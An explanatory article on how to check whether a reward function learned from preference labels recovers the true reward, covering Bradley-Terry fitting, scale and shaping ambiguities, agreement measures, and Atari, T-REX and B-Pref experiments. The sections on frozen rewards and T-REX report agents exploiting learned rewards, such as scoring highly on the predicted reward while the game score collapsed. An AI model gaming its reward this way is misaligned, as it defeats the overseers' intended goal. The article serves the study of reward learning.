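# Checking whether a learned reward function recovers the true reward: scale, ordering and scripted teachers

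## What labels reveal about a reward, and how two rewards are compared

In reward learning, a program uses people's judgements or demonstrations to infer a reward function, which assigns numbers to behaviour according to how good it is. Engineers then train an agent to score highly on that function. They use this method when they can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot write a formula for it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys its uses in video games, robotics and the training of language models such as InstructGPT. For InstructGPT, people ranked the model's responses, and a function fitted to those rankings supplied the score.

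Checking a learned reward function is hard because researchers cannot observe a person's true one directly. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, explain that researchers therefore rely on simulated users. The experimenter picks a reward function, hides it from the learner, generates feedback from it by a fixed rule, and compares it with the learned function at the end. This comparison is difficult because a learned function can be a hundred times smaller than the hidden one and still give the same best behaviour. It can also rank every outcome as the hidden one does and still lead to worse behaviour.

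### Rewards, returns and a scripted teacher

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, the actions available in them and a rule for how actions change the state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. In many tasks, later rewards are multiplied by increasing powers of a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. A segment is a short clip of a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards within the clip.

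The delivery game in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) is a convenient example. An agent moves over a grid one cell at a time. It loses 1 point for a step onto white road and 2 for a step onto brick. A coin in the cell adds 1 point, and a roadblock subtracts 1. The episode ends with +50 at the destination or −50 if the agent runs into a sheep.

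Suppose an agent produces two segments of three steps each. In the first, it crosses three white cells, one of which holds a coin, and collects rewards of −1, 0 and −1, for a return of −2. In the second, it crosses three brick cells, for a return of −6. A scripted teacher, which is a program that applies a fixed rule to the hidden reward, adds up the rewards in each segment and outputs the preference label "first segment better". The learner receives the two segments and the label, but not the returns.

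The label would have been the same for returns of −2 and −3. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) states that each choice gives at most one bit of information, and proposes a slider on which people mark how strongly they prefer one option. Most experiments still use the plain choice. The hidden function is called the ground-truth reward, and the fitted function is called the learned reward. The teacher in this example never makes mistakes. Other teachers choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the two returns, and some benchmarks script further kinds of mistake.

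### The Bradley-Terry model

Most methods that learn from such labels assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. For segments σ₁ and σ₂ with returns G(σ₁) and G(σ₂), the probability that the teacher prefers the first is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,[\,G(\sigma_1)-G(\sigma_2)\,]\right)}$$

The factor β is the rationality constant. At β = 0 every label is a coin flip, and at large β the teacher almost always picks the segment with the higher return. The two delivery segments lie 4 points apart, so a teacher with β = 1 picks the better one 98% of the time, and a teacher with β = 0.1 does so 60% of the time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses this rule, with β = 1 by default, to simulate people who compare responses from a language model. The paper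 justifies the rule on psychological grounds, because people are more likely to mislabel a pair when the two items are close in quality.

The learner fits a reward function by making the observed labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −log P(winner ≻ loser) over all labels.

Only differences between returns enter the formula. If the learner scores whole items, such as responses to a prompt, it can therefore add any constant to every score without changing any probability. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state this as the basic limit on what the fit can recover. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that, for a fixed set of items, the comparisons must form a strongly connected graph, so that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. If the data contain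 two groups of clips and no comparison between them, the offset between the groups is arbitrary, so scores can't be compared across groups.

The Bradley-Terry formula also requires odds to multiply along a chain, and real labels may violate this. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C at the same odds, then A must beat C nine times for every loss. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a reward can reproduce the labels exactly only if the odds factor in this way for every pair in the data. Otherwise the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average mismatch, weighting each pair by how often it appears. Showing different pairs to the same inconsistent labeller can therefore produce a different reward.

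A perfect fit doesn't prove that the learned reward is correct either. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), labellers who attend to some comparisons more than others generally violate the chain condition, but a consistent preference for concise answers or familiar formats satisfies it. That preference then becomes part of the learned reward and can't be detected from the fit. A scripted teacher that draws its labels from the formula has neither problem, so success with such a teacher shows that the learner works when its central assumption is true.

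### The constant that equal segments hide

The labels also don't determine the constant part of the per-step reward, and this second ambiguity can do more damage. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the total for each n-step segment by nc. These increases cancel when one segment's total is subtracted from the other's, so the probability of every label stays the same.

Two rewards can produce the same labels but have different best policies. Knox and colleagues consider a grid in which each step earns −1 until the agent reaches a goal, which ends the episode. The best policy takes the shortest route to the goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes each step earn +1, so the best policy avoids the goal forever. A teacher who compares segments of equal length gives the same labels under both rewards, so no number of these labels can distinguish them.

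The constant is harmless when all trajectories from a given state have the same length, because it then changes every return by the same amount. Knox and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why researchers often force every task to a fixed length. In their grid worlds, where episodes end at different times, learning from segment returns failed catastrophically with both human and synthetic labels unless they added a correction.

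*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited Bradley-Terry labels on all possible trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible step exactly. These fragments may differ in length, and the comparisons include single steps against an empty fragment whose return is zero, which fixes any constant added to every step's reward. The usual design compares only clips of equal length, so its labels cannot determine that constant.

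### What sets the size of a learned reward

The formula contains only the product of β and the returns, so doubling the reward and halving β gives the same probabilities. Knox and colleagues therefore drop β from their formula and treat it as part of the reward. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reaches the same point by deriving the Bradley-Terry model from noisy quality scores. The derivation requires setting the scale of the noise to 1, so the learned reward is measured in units of that noise.

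The earlier teacher with β = 0.1 picks the better delivery segment 60% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a reward gap of 0.4 from that rate, but the true gap is 4. The same happens with every other pair, so the learned reward is one tenth of the true size. This scale mismatch arises even though the learner fits the labels correctly.

Noisy labels also carry information that noiseless labels lack. If a noisy teacher labels the same pair many times, how often each option is preferred shows how far apart their returns are. A teacher who never errs gives the same answer every time, whether the gap is 4 or 400. Skalse and colleagues therefore rank noisy comparisons as strictly more informative than noiseless ones in the limit of infinite data, but they caution that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

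With error-free labels, once the learned reward orders every pair correctly, multiplying it by any number above 1 lowers the loss further. The loss on a correctly ordered pair with a learned gap Δ is log(1 + e^−Δ), which is about 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) gives the argument for linear models, where scaling up any solution that separates the data brings the loss closer to zero, but no finite solution reaches it.

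Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the weights of a linear predictor grow with the logarithm of the number of gradient descent steps, while their direction settles on the separator that leaves the widest margin around the closest examples. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the size of the weights. The proof also covers one layer of a deep network, with restrictions, so it is only a guide to how large reward networks behave. It suggests that if two networks are trained on the same clean labels, one for longer than the other, their rewards will differ far more in size than in how they order behaviour. Noisy labels do little to limit the growth if each pair appears only once and the network is flexible enough to fit every label, including the mistakes.

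Something outside the labels must then fix the size of the rewards. Often the size depends on when the engineer stops training, but it may also depend on a regulariser, an extra term in the loss. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds one that pulls the sum of the rewards in each training batch towards zero, which restrains extreme values. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a different penalty and proves that it yields a finite optimum, so preference probabilities do not drift towards 1.

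A bound on the network's output limits the scale of the learned reward most directly. If the last operation is a hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the total predicted rewards of two n-step segments can never differ by more than 2n, whatever their true rewards are. A delivery worth 50 points will get a predicted reward of at most 1. Comparing raw magnitudes in this case mostly measures the engineer's settings.

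### Potential shaping

One further kind of difference between rewards leaves the best policies untouched. Potential shaping adds to each step a term that depends only on the states before and after it:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential Φ can be any function of the state that equals zero in terminal states, where episodes end. Skalse and colleagues credit Andrew Ng and co-authors with the proof, in 1999, that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The reason is a cancellation. Along n steps from state s₀ to state sₙ the added terms collapse to the two ends:

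$$G'(\sigma) = G(\sigma) + \gamma^{n}\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In a complete episode, the last state is terminal and its potential is zero, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for every trajectory from that starting state, so the choice of actions cannot change it.

A short segment usually stops before the episode ends, so the final Φ term remains. Suppose that in the delivery game, without discounting, Φ is minus the number of steps to the destination. Two segments start 5 steps away. In the first, the agent heads straight for the destination over some brick, collects −4 and stops 2 steps away. In the second, it wanders past a coin, collects −2 and stops 6 steps away. The second segment is better under the original reward. Shaping adds 5 − 2 = 3 to the first and 5 − 6 = −1 to the second, so their totals become −1 and −3, and the first is better. The two rewards therefore produce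 opposite labels for this pair even though they have the same optimal policies.

Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry labels on segments of every length rule out any shaping of the reward, while labels on whole trajectories allow shaping if the potential is the same in all starting states. Segment labels therefore determine more about the reward than an agent needs to act well, and an evaluator who tests a learned reward on short segments may penalize it for a difference that doesn't affect the best policy.

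### Measures of agreement

Let x₁ to xₙ be the ground-truth values of n items, and y₁ to yₙ the learned values. The items can be steps, segments, trajectories or policies. The same two rewards can agree perfectly on one kind of item and badly on another, so an agreement figure is almost meaningless unless it comes with the kind of item compared.

Mean absolute error is the average of |xᵢ − yᵢ|. It is sensitive to any difference in scale and any constant shift, including those that the labels cannot determine.

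Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the learned reward puts in the right order. The right order can come from the ground truth or from the labels. Using the labels lets an evaluator apply the measure to real people, whose true reward is unknown. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call such prediction measures indirect, because the result depends on which pairs the validation set contains. Noisy labels also limit the score. On the delivery pair, even the true reward would agree with the β = 0.1 teacher only 60% of the time.

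Kendall's tau counts the same pairs on a scale from −1 to 1. With C pairs in the same order under both rewards and D in opposite order, the tau-b version is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_x)(N - T_y)}}, \qquad N = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

where Tₓ and T_y are the numbers of pairs tied under the true and the learned reward. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so 90% accuracy corresponds to a tau of 0.8.

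Pearson correlation uses the values as well as their order:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. It equals 1 exactly when one set of values is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks, and any change that preserves the order leaves it alone. Since Pearson correlation subtracts the averages, it ignores a constant added to every step. That is convenient in tasks of fixed length. In the delivery game, where episodes end at different times, it can mislead. Add 2 to every step, and a plain white cell earns 1 point where it used to cost 1, so the agent does best to keep moving for ever and never deliver. The original reward sends it to the destination, yet the two rewards have a perfect correlation over steps.

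Regret looks at consequences. Let J(π) be the expected ground-truth return of a policy π, let π* be the best policy under the ground truth, and let π̂ be the policy chosen with the learned reward. Then

$$\text{regret} = J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat{\pi})$$

A regret of zero means that nothing was lost. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also describe a relative version, which is 1 minus the ratio of the two returns. (Knox and colleagues use "regret" for a property of a segment, how far its actions fall short of the best available ones.) Regret is the measure closest to what users want, but it takes the most computation because it requires training or computing a policy first. Yu and colleagues warn that the result then depends on the training algorithm and the randomness of the environment as well as the reward.

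Regret is also specific to one environment, and Wilde and Alonso-Mora show that it may predict little about regret in another. In their example, a robot weighs path length against jerkiness, with true weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Two estimates of these weights, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have an alignment of 0.98, which is roboticists' term for the cosine of the angle between estimated and true weights. On a first route, the estimates' regrets are 0.08 and 0.52. With a different goal location, they are 0.17 and 0, which reverses the ranking. The paper also proves that an alignment below 1, however close to 1, places no bound on the reward lost.

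These are constructed cases, so a broad test was also run on three planning problems, involving a mobile robot, a simulated driver and an arm that serves drinks. The test used random weight vectors, without any learning, and treated each as an estimate of the others. Alignment and relative reward had an average Pearson correlation between 0.41 and 0.45. The correlation between relative reward in one instance of a problem and in another averaged 0.44 for the mobile robot, 0.48 for the driver and 0.80 for the arm. Both kinds of measure therefore provide some information, but neither can replace a test in the environment where the robot will work.

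### Three trajectories and a gamble

An example with three trajectories shows how the measures can give different results. The trajectories' true returns are 0, 4 and 10. One learned reward gives them returns of 0, 0.4 and 1, and another gives them 0, 9 and 10. The agent can choose between two policies. The first always produces the middle trajectory, and the second produces the worst or the best with equal probability.

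| | Learned returns 0, 0.4, 1 | Learned returns 0, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 4.2 | 1.67 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.85 |
| Learned value of the sure middle outcome | 0.4 | 9 |
| Learned value of the even gamble | 0.5 | 5 |
| Regret | 0 | 1 |

Under the true reward, the gamble is worth 5 on average and the sure outcome is worth 4, so the gamble is the better policy. The gamble is also better under the small copy, by 0.5 to 0.4. Under the other copy the sure outcome is better, by 9 to 5, so an agent that relies on that copy loses 1 point of expected true return. This harmful copy nevertheless has a much smaller absolute error than the small copy, and the three rank measures give both copies the same scores.

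Pearson correlation does separate them, but when it is below 1, a higher correlation does not always mean lower regret. Learned returns of 0, 5.1 and 10 have a correlation of 0.99 with the truth but still put the sure outcome ahead, with a regret of 1. Learned returns of 0, 1 and 10 have a lower correlation, 0.95, but lead to the right choice. The choice depends on whether the middle value is above or below the midpoint of the other two, and a correlation over three numbers does not isolate that.

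In a stochastic environment, a policy produces a distribution over trajectories, and its value is the average return. That average depends on how far apart the returns are as well as on their order, so two rewards can rank all trajectories the same way and still rank policies differently. If their returns have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1 over all trajectories, they also rank policies the same way, because one return is then a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and the same relationship holds for the averages.

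More labels will not fix the problem if they are noiseless. Knox and colleagues prove this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that yields either −10 or a prize, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. The three outcomes have the same order in both cases, so even an infinite set of error-free comparisons would be identical. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that noiseless comparisons convey only order, which in stochastic environments is not enough to recover the optimal policies. They also show that if a teacher could say which of two probability distributions over trajectories is better, the answers would determine the reward on every reachable step up to a positive scale factor and a shaping term, neither of which changes the ranking of policies. STARC, a later measure of the distance between two rewards, is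 zero only when they rank all policies the same way.

If nothing is random and every episode starts in the same state, a deterministic policy produces a single trajectory, so the order of whole trajectories is enough to find the best one, though the order of shorter segments may not be. In a second proof, Knox and colleagues use a task in which the agent can finish in one step with a large penalty or take a detour of two steps with smaller penalties. If the direct step has a reward of −10 and each detour step has −4, the detour is better because it totals −8. If each detour step has −6 instead, the detour totals −12 and is worse. A teacher who compares single steps ranks a detour step above the direct one in both versions, and so gives the same labels for two tasks with opposite solutions.

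## Atari and MuJoCo experiments, 2017 to 2019: labels from the known score and plots of returns

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks without giving them the score. The robotics tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and most require a jointed body to move forward. Each game and task has a known reward function, which served as the ground truth. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) still follows this procedure to fit ensembles of three reward models.

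### A scripted teacher that reads the score

The agent and the learned reward train at the same time. While the agent acts, a program cuts one- to two-second clips from its behaviour and sends them in pairs to a teacher. A neural network learns to predict reward from the teacher's labels, using the cross-entropy loss, and the agent trains on those predictions. The teacher is either a person, usually a hired contractor, or a program that Christiano and colleagues call a synthetic oracle.

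The oracle is a scripted teacher that always prefers the clip with the higher true return. If the returns are equal, it reports a tie, which the loss counts as half a preference for each clip. Ties are fairly common in games where points are rare, because both clips often earn nothing. Although the oracle makes no mistakes, the learner assumes that one label in ten is random, to allow for human error. This caps the predicted probability of a label at 95%, but the oracle's labels still put no upper limit on the size of the reward.

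The researchers also had to keep the environments from revealing the reward. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, since a network could otherwise learn to read the digits. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives some support for this precaution, reporting that a network trained on Seaquest with the score visible made noisy predictions once the score was removed. Christiano and colleagues also removed the ends of episodes, because an agent could learn that falling matters if the episode stopped whenever the robot fell over. In most tasks they replaced the ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn from the labels.

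On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 synthetic labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 labels they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. They also collected 700 human labels per task, which ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels worked better, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

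Atari needed more labels, with 5,500 per game in the human runs. For the synthetic runs, the paper's description repeats the robotics counts of 350, 700 and 1,400, but its results refer to 3,300 labels. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the 2018 follow-up by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, lists 5,500 and 3,300, so the larger counts are probably right. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse.

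All these results measure the agent's behaviour, so they test the learned reward only indirectly. *LEMUR* (2026) points out that an agent's return cannot distinguish a reward model that has recovered the teacher's reward from one that merely correlates with it in the states the agent visits. The robotics runs with 1,400 labels illustrate the problem. If the learned reward trained better agents than the true reward did, the two presumably differed in some useful way, so a high score does not show that they match exactly.

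### Why predicted rewards are normalised before training

Christiano and colleagues did not pass the network's raw output to the agent. They shifted and rescaled it to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation:

$$\tilde r = s\,\frac{\hat r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r̂ is the raw prediction, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions, and s is the standard deviation the engineer wants. If one network's predictions are exactly a hundredth of another's, its μ and σ are also a hundredth as large, so the agent receives the same rewards from both.

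The labels don't determine the scale of the learned reward. In theory the scale doesn't affect which policy is best, but in practice the training algorithm has settings that depend on it. One is the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for acting unpredictably that keeps the agent exploring. If the predicted rewards are very large, the bonus becomes negligible, and if they are very small, the agent earns most of its return by acting at random. Christiano and colleagues scaled the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for robotics and 0.05 for Atari. They note that changing the learning rate and the entropy bonus would have had the same effect, but using 0.05 let them keep their settings for the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues also chose 0.05, by trial and error, and renormalised every 100,000 steps. They describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the scale of the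 reward.

Normalisation also matters when averaging the outputs of several networks. Christiano and colleagues normalised each predictor in their ensemble separately before averaging. Otherwise, the network with the largest outputs would have dominated the average.

Setting the mean to zero adds a constant to the reward at every step. This is harmless here because the researchers had already removed the ends of episodes, but the same normalisation may do harm in a task where episodes end naturally.

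### Plots of learned against true reward

Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward directly with the true reward. They trained agents on nine Atari games with expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 preference labels per game, which in most runs came from a synthetic oracle. If an agent scored badly with the oracle's labels, either the reward network had failed to fit the reward or the agent had failed to maximise it. To find out which, they fixed the agent and the reward network at the end of a successful run and let the agent play. They split the play into sequences of 25 steps, the length of the labelled clips, and of 1,000 steps, then made scatter plots of each sequence's true and learned rewards.

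A perfect result in such a plot is a rising straight line, which has a Pearson correlation of 1. By this standard, the networks trained on synthetic labels did reasonably well in most games, and better over 1,000 steps than over 25. The networks trained on human labels clearly fell short in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because people were rewarding something other than the game score.

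The plots also showed that the training loss could be misleading. In Enduro, a racing game, the loss stayed at more than four times its lowest possible value, the worst fit of any game, yet the network's predictions correlated highly with the score and the agent played well. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by one point, and the oracle still labels the higher-scoring clip as better. The network didn't fit these tiny differences, but it did learn the important events, such as crashes.

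The sizes of rewards are harder to learn than their order, because the oracle's labels show only which clip has the higher reward. Ibarz and colleagues observe that to tell a reward of 11 from one of 100 when both beat a reward of 10, the network needs comparisons with something in between. For example, if one event is worth 10 points and another is worth either 11 or 100, a clip with two of the first event beats a clip with one of the second only if the second is worth 11. Without such a pair, the labels don't show which value is right. Ibarz and colleagues saw this problem in Seaquest, where the labels failed to convey how many more points the agent gets for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. The agent never learned to surface, though the missing episode ends also contributed, because staying down gave it more time to shoot.

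### What happened when the learned reward was frozen

Ibarz and colleagues also took the learned reward from the best run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In no game did the new agents do significantly better than agents trained while the reward was still changing, although a fixed reward might be expected to make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The predicted return kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour to which the network assigned too much reward.

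Hero is the most instructive of the three because its learned reward had agreed well with the true one over 1,000 steps. The points in that plot came from an agent that had trained alongside the network, so the teacher had already labelled plenty of similar behaviour. A new agent explores differently and can reach situations that have no labels. In joint training, the teacher sees a new way to exploit the reward as soon as it becomes common and labels it as bad, but nobody corrects it when the reward is frozen. Ibarz and colleagues also blame the weaker agreement over 25 steps, since an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment.

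Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure when they collected labels only at the start of training. On Pong, some of their agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played the same rally endlessly.

### T-REX: predictions beyond the best demonstration

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The method learns a reward from a ranked set of poor demonstrations and uses it to train an agent that should outperform all of them. For each of eight Atari games, they trained an agent on the true score, saved it at intervals and recorded 12 episodes from the saved versions. They ranked the episodes by true return, which gives 66 pairs per game.

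Except in Enduro, where it compared whole episodes, the network was trained on about 6,000 pairs of pieces, each 50 to 100 observations long. Each piece inherited the rank of its episode, so a dull stretch of a good episode could be labeled better than an excellent stretch of a worse one. This could not happen with the oracle of Christiano and colleagues. The piece from the better episode also had to start no earlier in its episode than the other piece did, which made the network more likely to give high rewards to screens from later in the game.

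Brown and colleagues then plotted the predicted return of whole episodes against their true return. For the robotics tasks, the plots included episodes much better than any demonstration. A solid line marked the range of the demonstrations, and a dashed line extended it beyond the best one. If the points stay near the dashed line, the network predicts higher returns for episodes that are better than any demonstration. The table gives the researchers' interpretation of the Atari plots alongside the trained agents' scores, averaged over 30 games for the best of three runs.

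| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX agent | Extrapolation in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | accurate |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | accurate |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | accurate |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | accurate |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | accurate |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | weaker |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | weaker |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | weaker |

In all five games with a good plot, the agent beat the best demonstration, so a good plot was some evidence that the agent would do well. A weak plot did not reliably indicate how the agent would do. The Hero agent scored zero, while the Q\*bert agent scored forty times as much as the best demonstration. The Q\*bert agent had learned to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed.

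Brown and colleagues attribute a failure on the Ant robotics task to weak correlation in its plot, but the plot and the failure come from different sets of demonstrations. The plot shows the reward learned from the worst 12 demonstrations, and with that reward the agent travelled 4.93, further than the best of them at 1.56. The failure occurred with a set of 40 demonstrations, where the agent travelled 7.34 and the best demonstration 54.64.

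It is also a little surprising that the good plots are so straight. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, prove that when three trajectories are only ranked and the learned returns of the best and worst are fixed, the loss is lowest when the middle one's learned return is halfway between them, whatever its true return. If the true returns are 0, 4 and 10, and the best and worst are fixed at their true values, the middle trajectory gets 5. Any spacing closer to the true returns must have another source, presumably that the network has to build every return from frames that many episodes share.

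### How to read a plot of returns

The choice of episodes matters most. Suppose that seven episodes have true returns of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 90 and 100, and that a learned reward gives them 0, 20, 40, 60, 100, 90 and 80. The Pearson correlation is 0.95 and the plot looks convincing, but the three best episodes are in reverse order. An agent that picks the episode with the highest learned return gets a true return of 80 instead of 100. A high correlation is easy to reach when episodes range from terrible to excellent play, and it is weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate at the top of the range, where a trained agent should end up.

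What a plot of returns can show also depends on which agents produced the episodes. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) extended T-REX to D-REX, which creates its own ranking by adding more and more noise to an imitation of the demonstrator. The paper's held-out episodes came from agents that had trained longer on the true reward. A plot of such episodes can show that the learned reward recognises good play, but not whether it also overrates some kind of bad play, because training on the true reward doesn't encourage agents to play that way.

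Better players often survive longer, so even with a reward of +1 per step, total reward can rise with the true return. To check for this, Brown and colleagues trained agents on that reward in the D-REX paper, and D-REX outperformed them in every game except Pong.

T-REX and D-REX both rescale the predicted returns to the range of the true returns before plotting one against the other. For example, learned returns of 0, 0.4 and 1 for true returns of 0, 4 and 10 would fall exactly on the diagonal, hiding a tenfold difference in scale. The plots can still be used to check order and linear agreement, but points near the diagonal are not evidence that the learned reward has the right scale.

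The agent may not maximise the reward shown in the plot. For Atari, the T-REX researchers passed each predicted reward through a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range 0 to 1, before giving it to the agent. The sigmoid preserves the order of single-step rewards but can change the order of their totals. For example, three steps with predicted rewards of 6, 0 and 0 have a higher total than three steps of 1 each, but after the sigmoid the totals are about 2.0 and 2.2. The paper mentions the sigmoid only in connection with training, so the plotted returns may not include it.

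Neither the T-REX paper nor the D-REX paper gives a correlation coefficient, though the latter describes "relatively strong correlation" across most tasks. When Chen and colleagues ran D-REX on their own demonstrations, they measured average correlations of 0.845 on HalfCheetah, 0.621 on Ant and −0.023 on Hopper. They were promoting a rival method, for which they report 0.94 or more on all three. But D-REX reached 0.797 on Hopper when they generated the noisy trajectories in another way, so the coefficient depends on the data as well as the method. They also chose the best-correlated of five learned rewards before training each agent, which requires knowing the true reward.

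Later papers report numbers more often, but they use different measures. *IQ-Learn* (2021) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.99 over whole Hopper episodes. *LEMUR* mainly uses Spearman correlation over single steps, and warns that this can be high even when the reward orders whole behaviours wrongly. *PRIMT* (2025) reports R² values, including −4.72 for an earlier method on a door-opening task. A squared correlation cannot be negative, so this R² must measure prediction error, and a wrong scale or offset can lower it even when the order is perfect. Other researchers have since turned the correlation of episode returns into a formal distance between rewards, but scatter plots remain common. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to compare learned and true rewards segment by segment.

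## B-Pref: six scripted teachers and a learned reward of a different size

The oracle in the Atari and MuJoCo experiments never preferred the worse clip, but people sometimes do. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around a scripted teacher whose faults an experimenter can switch on one at a time. The teacher is scripted because testing many methods on real people is too slow. *B-Pref* also plots the learned reward beside the true one, and the two differ in size but seem to rise and fall together.

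### How the teacher produces a label

The program, SimTeacher, receives two segments of equal length and the ground-truth reward for every step. It then applies four rules in order.

1. If both segments have a return below a skip threshold, the teacher gives no label and the learner discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
2. If the two returns differ by less than an equality threshold, the teacher reports a tie.
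3. Otherwise the teacher draws a preference at random from the Bradley-Terry model.
4. With probability ε, the teacher reverses the preference it has just drawn, as a person might press the wrong key.

The third rule puts a weighted return into the Bradley-Terry formula. For a segment of H steps, this return is

$$G_\gamma(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

Unlike the usual discount, this one gives the last step of the clip full weight and earlier steps progressively less, which imitates a person who mainly remembers how the clip ended. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the first step has a weight of about 0.006, and the last ten steps make up about two thirds of the total weight. The skip and equality rules use the undiscounted return.

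Lee and colleagues define six teachers. The first is the Oracle, and each of the other five differs from it in a single setting, to isolate the effect of one fault.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | always prefers the higher return |
| Stoc | β = 1 | errs more often when returns are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | reverses one label in ten, whatever the returns |
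| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | refuses pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | equality threshold above 0 | reports a tie when returns are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | judges mostly by the end of the clip |

(An appendix to the paper prints the Mistake teacher's error rate as 0, evidently a slip.)

The thresholds for Skip and Equal cannot be a fixed number of points, because a gap of 2 points may be trivial in one task and large in another. Lee and colleagues therefore tie them to the agent's current performance. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, write out the rule for both teachers:

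$$\delta = \frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}}\,\epsilon_{\text{adapt}}$$

T is the length of an episode, R_avg is the current policy's average true return per episode, and ε_adapt is 0.1. The threshold is therefore a tenth of the policy's average return over the length of one segment. Suppose that episodes last 1,000 steps, segments last 50 and the policy averages 400 points per episode. An average segment then returns 20 points, and the threshold is 2. Skip refuses a pair of segments that return 1.5 and 0.8 points, and Equal reports a tie between segments that return 20 and 21. In the second pair, Oracle always picks the segment with 21 points, Mistake picks it 90% of the time and Stoc picks it 73% of the time. Once the policy averages 800 points, the threshold rises to 4, so Skip and Equal become more demanding as the agent improves.

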